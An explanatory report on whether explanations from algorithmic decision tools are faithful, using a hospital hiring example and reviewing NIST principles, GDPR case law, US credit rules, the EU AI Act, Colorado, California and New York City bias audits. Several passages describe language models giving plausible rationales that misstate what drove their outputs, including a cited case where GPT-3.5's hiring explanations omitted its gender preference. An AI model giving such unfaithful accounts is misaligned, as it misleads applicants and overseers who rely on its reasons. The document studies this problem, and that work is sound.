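# How audits, human review and procurement check explanations of algorithmic decisions

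## What it means for an explanation of a decision to be accurate

A decision tool is software that scores, ranks, recommends or decides about a person. Employers use these tools to screen job applicants, hospitals to triage patients, and lenders and public agencies to sort applications and claims. Some are points systems simple enough to work through on paper, and others are language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many tools also supply an explanation, which here means any statement of why the tool produced that output about that person.

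In a bias audit, auditors compare an algorithmic decision tool's outcomes across demographic groups. In human review, a person with authority to change the decision examines individual outputs. Before signing a contract, buyers question the provider, the company that builds or sells the tool. All of these people may look at explanations at some point, but it is much less clear whether any of them finds out if the explanations are true. That depends on what it means for an explanation to be true.

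Suppose a hospital advertises a nursing post and gets 2,000 applications. It uses a language model to read each one, reject it or put it forward, and write a three-sentence rationale, which is an explanation in ordinary language from the same model that produced the output. The hospital is the tool's deployer, the organisation that uses it to make decisions. One applicant has ten months of ward experience and, earlier in her career, a two-year gap in employment. The tool rejects her, and the hospital copies the rationale into its letter to her, which says that she lacks ward experience.

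But if the tool had reacted to the gap, resubmitting her application would show it. The tool would reject her again with five years of ward work added, and would put her forward if only the gap were closed. The applicant doesn't know this, so she might sensibly take a ward job for a year, apply again and get the same answer.

### Four properties of an explanation

Her letter gives an explanation that she can read without help. The explanation is also plausible, the usual term for one that readers find convincing, since ten months is not long and hospitals do care about ward experience. But it is not faithful, which means that it does not accurately represent what drove the tool's output in her case.

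A reader can easily check from the text alone whether an explanation exists, is readable and is plausible. Checking whether it is faithful also requires evidence about the tool, because a faithful explanation has to match how the tool works.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, separates most of these properties in its principles for explainable AI. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set them out as follows:

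- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- *Meaningful*: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the system's process.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions its designers built it for, and only when it has enough confidence in its output.

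The *Explanation* principle sets no standard of quality. Phillips and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy both *Explanation* and *Meaningful* with an explanation that misdescribes how the system works. The hospital's tool does this. No principle requires an explanation to be plausible, since *Meaningful* concerns understanding, and a person can understand an explanation without believing it. The principles are a proposal and are not binding. They also allow short explanations. A tornado warning omits the forecasters' grounds for issuing it, and Phillips and colleagues think brevity is right there because people have to act fast. Brevity can justify leaving out detail, but it doesn't justify naming the wrong cause.

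Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the standard statement of the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They credit earlier work for the distinction, including Herman's *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017), which used the terms "persuasive" and "descriptive". A descriptive explanation matches the underlying model as closely as its format allows, while a persuasive one gives up some of that match to suit the reader. Herman worried about researchers who grade explanations by people's reactions to them. People trust explanations that fit their expectations, so this kind of grading tends to favor methods that cater to those expectations.

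Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness, meaning whether it matches how the model reached its decision. Anyone who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that people perform better with an explanation does not establish that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users do better with this system because the sensible-looking highlights accompany the right answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. They worry most about a judge who receives a prediction about reoffending and takes a convincing explanation to be the model's actual reasoning.

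### How tools produce explanations

Explanations are usually principal reasons, feature weights or rationales, and some of these are tied much more closely to the tool than others because of how they are produced.

A US lender that refuses credit must name the principal reasons, meaning the main factors in its decision. Under the Federal Reserve's official commentary on Regulation B, the rule that governs these notices, a lender that uses a points system may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. It then names the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant gets 12 points for length of residence, where people who barely passed average 30, and 20 points for age of car, where they average 25. The shortfalls are 18 and 5, so length of residence comes first. The lender may use the average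 of all applicants instead, which can change the order. The notice can read "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The commentary discourages listing more than four reasons because a longer list is unlikely to help.

A feature weight is a number that represents how much one input contributed to the output. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, compute these weights from outside, by querying the tool. LIME, as Phillips and colleagues describe it, submits many near-copies of the case, fits a simple model to the tool's outputs and uses that model's weights. SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose a typical approved borrower has a risk score of 0. Switching only the debts to a particular applicant's level raises the score to 3, switching only the credit history raises it to 1, and switching both raises it to 5. If debt switches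 first, it adds 3 and history adds 2. If history switches first, it adds 1 and debt adds 4. Averaging over the two orders gives debt a weight of 3.5 and history 1.5, which sum to the full difference of 5.

Lenders can also turn weights into principal reasons. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for this, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines in detail. The procedure groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, divides the distance from an approved reference profile among those factors by the averaging just described, and names the factors with the largest shares. A different reference profile would give different shares, so the calculation does not guarantee a faithful result. Still, it connects the reasons to the tool because it uses the tool's own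 scores.

A rationale comes with no such calculation. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, appends it to the text and repeats until it reaches a stopping point (*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, 2026). The hospital's model produces the word "reject" this way. It then produces "because she lacks ward experience" the same way, from the instructions, the application and its own verdict. It never looks up what caused the verdict. The reason it gives may well be the true one, since the same network processed the same application, but it may instead be the reason hospitals usually give for turning a nurse down.

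A rationale is generated text, not a log of the computation. According to *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), a language model asked why it gave an answer offers a justification in terms of content, not a trace of its internal activity. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) states that such explanations are often plausible but may be unrelated to the computation behind the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) treats their faithfulness to that computation as an open question. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models gave more faithful explanations, but that prompting could make explanations more convincing without making them more faithful. Some tools write their reasoning before the verdict, so the text can influence the outcome, but whether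 it did has to be tested.

Good ratings from readers do not show that an explanation is accurate, because a system that predicts well and then attaches a persuasive explanation would earn the same ratings as one whose explanation was correct. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) makes this point about language models that explain human choices, but it also applies to models that explain their own. If the hospital's recruiters read all 2,000 rationales and found them clear and sensible, the hospital would still not know whether the rationales were accurate.

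### Omitted factors and false ones

An explanation can be unfaithful in two ways, which *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls incompleteness and unsoundness. An explanation is incomplete if it leaves out a factor that had a causal effect on the answer, and unsound if it cites a factor that had none.

The nurse's rationale is incomplete because it omits the gap, and unsound because it cites ward experience, which the tool did not weigh. An explanation can also have only one of these faults. The same rationale would have been sound but incomplete if the tool had weighed both facts. A rationale that cited both facts when the tool weighed only the gap would have been complete but unsound.

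An explanation that cites a factor that made no difference misdirects the applicant into trying to fix it, while one that omits a factor that mattered hides it from everyone, including people who would object to it. Luo and colleagues reproduce an example of omission from Matton and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5, now an old model, chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 70 to 74 percent of trials, regardless of which of the two candidate descriptions she was given. Its explanations never gave gender as a reason, and each one, read alone, looks like an ordinary comparison of skills and experience.

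Almost no three-sentence rationale could be strictly complete, because dozens of details in an application may each change the output a little. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this problem because an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a determined critic can nearly always find a case where it fails. They proposed asking how faithful an explanation is instead of whether it is perfectly faithful. Measuring the degree requires a formal definition, and Shanklin and colleagues show that the existing ones can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. These difficulties don't matter in the nurse's case, where the omitted factor reversed the decision and the cited one had no effect.

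### Wrong decisions and wrong data

An explanation can be faithful even when the decision is bad. Suppose a hospital's hiring tool rejects a nurse because of a gap in her employment, and its rationale cites the gap. The explanation is faithful, though the hospital might think it absurd to reject her for time spent caring for a parent. Faithful explanations are most useful in such cases because they show a reviewer what went wrong. The tool can also correctly reject an unsuitable applicant but give a reason that played no part in the decision. NIST therefore distinguishes explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise advise against using the correct answers to grade faithfulness, since people need to understand a model's mistakes as much as its successes.

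Errors in the data are a separate problem. Suppose the nurse never had a gap, and the software that extracted the dates from her application misread a year. A rationale that cited the gap would accurately describe how the tool reached its decision, but it would be false about her. She could still use it, by writing back with the right dates.

Checking a stated reason against the file is a poor test of faithfulness, because a reason can be true of an applicant without having affected the decision. Suppose a system rejects a nurse's application and cites her lack of ward experience, which played no part in the rejection. A reviewer who opens the application will find ten months of ward experience, agree that this is rather little, and move on to the next case.

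### The comparison with human reasons

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) question why explanations from software should meet a higher standard than explanations from people. A human recruiter who turned the nurse down would also give a reason, and nobody would verify it. They argue that much human decision-making depends on factors below the level of conscious belief, and they quote a researcher who thinks that liking an applicant in the first few seconds decides much of the outcome. People are often wrong about their own motives and good at inventing reasons afterwards.

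Phillips and colleagues reviewed the psychological research for NIST and concluded that people's explanations of their own judgements are largely unreliable. In studies of "choice blindness", participants readily give reasons for selections they never made. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society about research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, notes that judges, recruiters and doctors do not have to explain every decision. The researchers suspect that people demand more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand human decision-makers.

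Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they think demands to see a tool's inner workings set the bar higher than is necessary or helpful. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the double standard argument to two premises and then disputes it. The premises are that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, and that if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also reject the conclusion and argue that some situations justify a higher standard for algorithms.

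One can accept that people are opaque and still reject the conclusion, because a tool can be easier to test than a person even if both are equally opaque. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that an investigator with access to an algorithm can ask how its decision would have differed if some feature of the applicant had been different, but cannot meaningfully ask a person the same question. The hospital can close the gap in the nurse's application, submit the edited version to the same tool and compare the results. A recruiter who gets the edited version remembers the original and can guess the purpose of the test. The test also doesn't require examining the tool's inner workings, so Zerilli and colleagues' complaint does not apply to it.

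Researchers can run a similar test on people, but only across large groups. Chicago Booth, the business school, describes an experiment with résumés, half with white-sounding names and half with African American-sounding names. The résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks. This is strong evidence about employers as a group, but it cannot show why a particular recruiter turned down a nurse.

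A language model picks its words partly at random, so a tester who reruns a tool may have to submit each version of an application several times. The tester also needs the version of the tool that made the decision and the original application exactly as the tool received it. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the advantage of algorithms over human deciders appears only if rules require organisations to store an algorithm's components, including its training data, and open them to examination and experiment. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. The nurse does not have this access. The hospital may have it, or perhaps only the provider does.

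## Where the law requires an explanation to be true

Laws on automated decisions require explanations to be "clear", "meaningful", "specific" or "accurate", and each word sets a different standard. The nurse's rejection letter was clear and specific but not accurate, so whether the hospital broke the law by sending it depends on which of these words the law uses.

A requirement that explanations be accurate also does little if nobody tests them. Assessing each law therefore means finding out whether the organisation must give an explanation, whether the explanation must be accurate, and whether anyone checks its accuracy.

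### Finding the law that applies

Whether the law requires an explanation usually depends more on the kind of decision than on the kind of software. A US lender that refuses credit must give reasons whether it used a points system, a neural network or a loan officer's judgement. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions on any subject, but its right to an explanation applies mainly to those that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Colorado and California have rules, effective 1 January 2027, for automated decisions in listed fields such as hiring, housing and lending.

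Suppose a recruiter at the hospital reads the tool's verdict on the nurse before sending the letter. Colorado's law would still apply if the verdict affected the outcome and was more than a trivial factor. California's rules would not apply if the recruiter knew how to interpret the verdict, analysed it along with any other relevant information and had authority to change the decision. Under the GDPR, the answer would depend largely on whether the recruiter really made the decision or just passed on the tool's verdict. US federal law would not help the nurse, because it requires reasons for credit decisions but has no general equivalent for job applicants.

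The words "plain", "concise" and "intelligible" concern the reader and correspond to the NIST principle called *Meaningful*. "Accurately" and "actually" concern the tool and correspond to *Explanation accuracy*. The decisive word is often outside the main text of the law. In US credit law it is in the official commentary, in the EU it is in a court judgment, and in Colorado it appeared in draft rules made under the statute.

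### The EU and the ten-euro phone contract

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require an organisation that obtains someone's data to tell that person about any automated decision-making and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 lets the person ask for the same information, even after the decision. Article 12 requires the answer to be concise, intelligible and in plain language. None of these articles expressly requires the explanation to be true. Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached, but recitals only guide interpretation.

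The leading case on these provisions is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile operator refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order and claimed a trade secret. It had already told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this information did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The decision became final, but the company sent her nothing more. Vienna's city council, which was responsible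 for enforcing the decision, declined because it thought the company had already said enough. CK then asked the Administrative Court in Vienna to have the decision enforced.

That court saw clear indications that the information the company had given CK was contrary to the facts. The information showed very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

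CK was fortunate that her explanation contradicted the outcome, because anyone could see that something was wrong. The nurse's rationale fits her rejection, so she has no reason to suspect it.

#### The expert's list

The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose. The expert listed four things as a minimum:

- the personal data about CK that the company had processed to form each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
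- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that CK received on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone in an age band gets the same number.

With these, CK could recalculate her own score. Suppose the formula simply adds up the values, hers are 30, 10 and 20, and the company reports a score of 60. The total is correct, but the company could have written the formula afterwards to produce it. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and the six months after CK's, all calculated under the same rule, because it is much harder to invent a formula that fits a year of scores than one that fits a single score. In the Vienna court's view, nobody could verify that the company's account was consistent and accurate unless the company disclosed the information the expert had specified.

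The list suits a scoring formula with a few factors, but it would not work for the hospital's language model, which has no formula short enough for a person to work through. A tester can still apply the idea behind the list of other scores by comparing what an explanation implies about other cases with what the tool did in them.

#### What the Court required

In question 3(a), the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether information is "meaningful" only if it is extensive enough for the recipient to determine whether it is accurate, meaning whether the decision was really based on it. The Vienna court thought the right would otherwise be useless, since any organisation could supply incorrect information.

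The Court of Justice combined question 3(a) with two others and considered whether a person may demand an exhaustive explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. It held that a person may demand an explanation of both in a concise and intelligible form, but it did not answer question 3(a) itself with a yes or no.

The Court based its reasoning partly on a comparison of language versions of the GDPR. Where the English version says "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese words are closer to "useful", the Romanian to "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish to "important". The Court treated these meanings as complementary. The ruling's phrase about procedure and principles comes from the Czech and Polish versions, which use words with those meanings for "logic".

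The Court also reasoned that people cannot properly contest an automated decision, as Article 22(3) allows, without understanding the reasons for it. Reading Article 15 together with recital 71, it found "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism worked and of its result.

The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be true. A company does not meet this standard by describing a procedure it might have used, or one that would usually lead to such a score, however well written the description is. If the GDPR right covered the nurse's rejection, the hospital's letter would not meet the standard.

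The Court also ruled that just sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Complexity does not excuse an organisation from explaining. The person must be able to understand which of their data the tool used. For the nurse, that would reveal little, because the model processed her whole application.

For profiling like CK's, the Court more usefully suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of the extent to which a change in her data would have led to a different result. The hospital could similarly tell the nurse, "Without the gap in your employment, the tool would have put you forward." The nurse can understand that, and the hospital can test it by running the tool on an edited application. But the Court proposed such statements because they are transparent and intelligible, and it did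 not require anyone to test them.

On the contradictory score, it held that if the company had never sent CK the profile it supplied to the operator, she could obtain that profile through her right of access to her personal data. But an explanation of why the two results differed was part of the "logic involved", so the company had to provide one. An organisation must therefore explain a contradiction once it has come to light.

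The ruling does not require an explanation to be detailed enough for its recipient to verify. A later claimant could argue that it implies such a requirement, because the Court wanted people to be able to contest decisions effectively, and someone who cannot tell a true explanation from a false one is badly placed to do that. But the Vienna court had put almost exactly this point to the Court of Justice, and the ruling does not adopt it.

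#### Trade secrets

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access wherever a trade secret was at stake was incompatible with that requirement, because a member state cannot decide in advance what the GDPR requires the authority or court to weigh case by case.

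An authority in this position would hold both the explanation and the confidential details behind it, so it could easily compare them. The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority or court should independently verify that the company's information was accurate, but the ruling covers only the weighing of interests. Article 58 of the GDPR lets supervisory authorities demand all the information they need for their tasks, so they can test an explanation, but the ruling does not oblige them to do so.

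Litigation is also a slow way to find out whether an explanation is true. The Court gave its judgment in February 2025, more than five years after the October 2019 decision in CK's favour, and left the Vienna court to decide her case.

### US credit law

US lenders have had to state accurate reasons for much longer. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, a rule from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), applies to nearly all lenders and to both personal and commercial credit. A lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant within 30 days and either state its principal reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot just cite internal policy or a failure to reach the qualifying score.

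The official interpretations, a commentary published with the regulation, require the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered" or scored. If a lender uses a scoring system, it may only give reasons that relate to factors the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. For example, if the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must name it, even if the applicant would not see what a car has to do with repaying a loan. If a loan officer made the decision, the reasons must come from the parts of the record that the officer reviewed.

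Regulation B also supplies sample forms that list common reasons. Under the regulation's Appendix C, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, a lender should not tick a reason just because it is the closest one listed. For example, some lenders consider references from banks but ignore those from finance companies. If such a lender turns someone down for a lack of bank references, it should write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would also cover the finance company references it ignored.

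However, the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can read simply "length of residence". An applicant would learn more from the statement that the Court of Justice suggested for CK.

#### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB applied these duties to algorithms in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. A footnote addressed methods that explain a model from outside by approximating it, a group that includes LIME and SHAP. The CFPB wrote that lenders using these methods must still be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

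Circular 2023-03 discussed the sample forms again. The CFPB explained that if an algorithm refuses someone credit because of their profession, a notice that cites "insufficient projected income" would probably fail. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of particular purchases, citing "purchasing history" would not be enough either.

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The duty remained, because the circulars had only applied an existing rule. The official interpretations also have a firmer legal position than the circulars had. As the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2014) explained in an appendix to Regulation B, section 706(e) of the Act protects lenders that follow these interpretations in good faith, and the interpretations form part of the official commentary except in unusual circumstances. The circulars were separate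 from that commentary, and the CFPB left the commentary's wording on accuracy in place when it withdrew them. The warning about ticking the closest reason was still in the regulation in August 2026.

Lenders therefore still have to give accurate reasons, but they no longer have a federal document explicitly telling them to validate their explanation method. A careful lender would validate it anyway, because it would struggle to defend a disputed notice without knowing whether the method works.

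Applicants can sue over a false notice, and government examiners can ask a lender how it arrives at its reasons. Regulation B also requires lenders to keep consumer applications for 25 months, along with the information they used to evaluate them, so some of the evidence should exist. But it requires no test before a notice goes out and no regular sampling afterwards. An applicant who receives a plausible but false reason has little motive to sue.

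### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act of 2024 adds a right to ask the deployer of certain high-risk AI systems for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The systems covered are those listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. They include tools for recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and emergency patient triage.

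Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. The GDPR usually provides it when software decides alone, so the new article matters most when a person makes the decision based on a tool's output, as the hospital's recruiter might.

Article 86 of the AI Act does not expressly require the explanation to be accurate. The Court of Justice could read "meaningful" as it did in CK's case, since the purpose is similar: the Act's preamble describes the explanation as a basis for exercising one's rights. But the Court has not yet interpreted Article 86, and its wording may allow a deployer to leave out the tool's reasons. "The tool recommended rejection and our recruiter agreed" describes the system's role without giving those reasons, and it is unclear whether the "main elements of the decision" include them.

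Read literally, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. A week before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus entered into force and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (the date for Annex III) and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties are in Chapter III of the Act, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, on enforcement, so the postponement does not cover it on this reading.

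Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, which are defined in Article 6, part of Chapter III. If the postponement covers Article 6 as well, a deployer can argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027. The amended Article 113 sets the dates, so it should show whether Article 6 is postponed. Until a court or regulator settles the point, it is safer for a deployer to assume that people can already ask for an explanation.

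The Act does not require routine testing of these explanations. Under Article 85, a person who doubts an explanation can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems.

### Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces an earlier AI law that never took effect. It covers tools whose output "materially influences" decisions about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the new law's start. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the start date as 1 January 2027.

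After an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. The deployer must also tell the person how to request further details, such as the tool's name, version and developer and the types and sources of personal data it used. The statute does not mention reasons. The hospital could arguably satisfy this part of the statute by writing to the nurse that it rejected her after an automated system read her application and recommended rejection.

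The attorney general's rules were meant to specify the required content, and a draft from August 2026 went further than the statute. That draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require the deployer to state the principal reasons for the outcome specifically. It would also require all the deployer's communications under the law to be "straightforward and accurate" and not false or misleading. Together, these provisions would require the stated reasons to be accurate.

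The draft also covered inferences. In one example, an employer rejects an applicant because of what a tool inferred about her socioeconomic status from her employment history and location. The employer would have to disclose the inference and the data behind it. The employer can do this if the tool calculates a separate figure for socioeconomic status. But a language model may make such an inference without writing it down, and the employer could then discover it only by testing.

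The Colorado Department of Law gave some of this responsibility to providers, whose instructions should include, "as appropriate", ways to determine the reasoning and primary factors behind an output. This would help a hospital only if the provider had a reliable method. An instruction to read the model's rationale would not help.

The draft changed before it became law. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* set a hearing for 26 October, and a revised version appeared earlier that month. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that several of the revised provisions went beyond the statute. A duty to give reasons would be an obvious target for that objection. Staney (2026) reports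 in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November. The adopted Rule 6.2 covers when an output is presumed to influence a decision, whereas the August version covered the format of notices. Anyone who has to comply should therefore use the adopted text and check whether it keeps the August wording on accuracy.

#### Exemptions and enforcement in Colorado

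Most of the law does not apply to hospitals and other organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy statute, except when they make employment decisions. A Colorado hospital would owe the rejected nurse an explanation, but not a patient whom a similar tool put at the back of the queue. Patients get a general notice that the hospital uses advanced technologies, and some further details if a tool decides whether they qualify for financial help.

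In Colorado, a deployer may withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it is doing so. Unlike a company under the GDPR, it does not have to give the withheld material to an authority or court to decide how much the person may see. A lender can use its federal credit notice as its Colorado notice too, if the notice meets Colorado's requirements.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the law gives individuals no new right to sue. Until 2030, if a violation can be cured, the attorney general must usually send a notice and allow 60 days to cure it before acting, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The Colorado General Assembly provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. Deployers must keep records for three years. These may include version identifiers for the tool, so a later investigator might at least learn which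 version to test.

Crenshaw quotes a statement by the attorney general's department that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations come into compliance, and objects that the statement is vague and not binding. The statement still suggests that a hospital which in good faith copies a model's false rationale into its letters would not be an early target. The office has so little staff time that it is unlikely to find many such letters unless recipients complain, and they have no easy way to know that they should.

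### California

California's regulations, issued under the state's consumer privacy law, cover fewer organisations than Colorado's law. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million, whereas Colorado's law has no size limit and includes nonprofits. California's regulations also cover only tools that "substantially replace" human decision-making, so they don't apply if a recruiter is genuinely involved in the decision.

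Where the rules apply, the business must give notice, before it uses the tool, of the categories of personal information that affect the output and how the business uses that output. Afterwards, a person can ask for more, including the tool's purpose, its output about them, how the business used that output, and how the tool processed their information to produce it, which includes the parameters.

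An account of how the tool processed someone's information ought to describe what really happened, because otherwise it would not be an account of the processing. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly about the "logic involved". This is still an inference, because Zweifel-Keegan's description of California's rules includes no express requirement that the explanation be accurate or that anyone test it. The state's privacy agency and attorney general can enforce the rules, but they would need a reason to suspect a particular explanation.

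Businesses must generally offer people a way to opt out of automated decisions or to appeal to a human. They need not do so for a hiring tool that they use solely to assess ability to perform, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A business that relies on this exemption has a reason to examine the tool's decisions, but the exemption does not require the tool's explanations to be true.

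### The answers for each law

| Law | Must the organisation explain? | Must the explanation be accurate? | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | Yes, mainly for significant decisions that software makes alone | Yes. It must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" | No routine test. Authorities and courts can investigate |
| US credit law, Regulation B | Yes, when a lender refuses credit, though sometimes only on request | Yes. Reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered" | No routine test. Applicants can sue and examiners can ask questions |
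| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, on request, for most high-risk uses in Annex III. The starting date is open to argument | Not expressly. The Court of Justice has yet to interpret "meaningful" here | No routine test. People can complain to a national authority |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Yes, about the decision and the tool's role. The August draft rules added principal reasons | Not expressly in the statute. The August draft rules required it | No routine test. Only the attorney general can enforce, usually after 60 days to cure |
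| California's automated-decision rules | Yes, on request, where a tool substantially replaces human decision-making | No express requirement in Zweifel-Keegan's account | No routine test in that account. State authorities can enforce |

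## What a bias audit of a hiring tool examines

None of these laws requires routine tests of explanations, but New York City does require regular bias audits of some hiring tools. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, bars employers from screening candidates with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has audited them for bias within the past year. It was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024).

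### The tools and the records

The New York City Administrative Code (2021) covers software that issues "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way. A computer must also have helped choose the inputs and their weights, so the law does not cover a points system that the personnel office designed by hand.

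If the hospital were in New York, it would need an audit for a tool that rejects nurses without human involvement. It would not need one if a recruiter treated the tool's result as one of several equally important considerations, even though the software and its mistakes would be the same.

The simplified output is the verdict, and the auditor does not have to examine the three-sentence rationale that comes with it. Stated reasons could enter the calculation if the tool gave them as tags, which the rules treat as simplified output. The rules' example is a tool that assigns a skill or trait to a candidate. If the hospital's tool sorted applicants under fixed labels such as "limited ward experience", and the hospital relied on those labels, the auditor would arguably have to calculate how often men and women received each one. Those rates would not show whether the reason affected the outcome.

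The auditor normally has to use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. Several employers can pool their records, but an employer may rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has set no standard for statistical significance or for test data, according to its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Auditors may not guess anyone's sex or race. They leave applicants who did not state them out of the calculation and report how many there were.

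The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool. The auditor also must not work for the employer or the provider, or have a significant financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors. A provider can commission an audit of its own tool, but the employer is still responsible for making sure the audit is done.

### Selection rates and impact ratios

For a tool that puts people forward or rejects them, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who advance. Dividing that by the rate of the most selected group gives the impact ratio. Suppose the hospital's 2,000 applications came from equal numbers of men and women:

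| Sex | Applicants | Put forward | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,000 | 270 | 27% | 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.90 |

The impact ratio would be 0.90 whether all 2,000 rationales were true, meaning that the tool decided each case for the reason it gave, or all were false, like the nurse's. In both cases the tool put forward the same 300 men and 270 women. The auditor could calculate the ratio from a spreadsheet with one column for sex and another for the outcome, without reading any of the rationales.

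A hidden factor can still affect the ratio. If the tool marks people down for gaps in employment, and more women than men have gaps, fewer women will advance. But the auditor sees only the total effect. The three-point difference at the hospital might come from gaps, from something else in the applications, or from chance. Even if the tool treated men and women alike, a difference at least that large would turn up about one time in seven. And if equal numbers of men and women had gaps, the ratio could be 1.00 while every letter the hospital sent was false.

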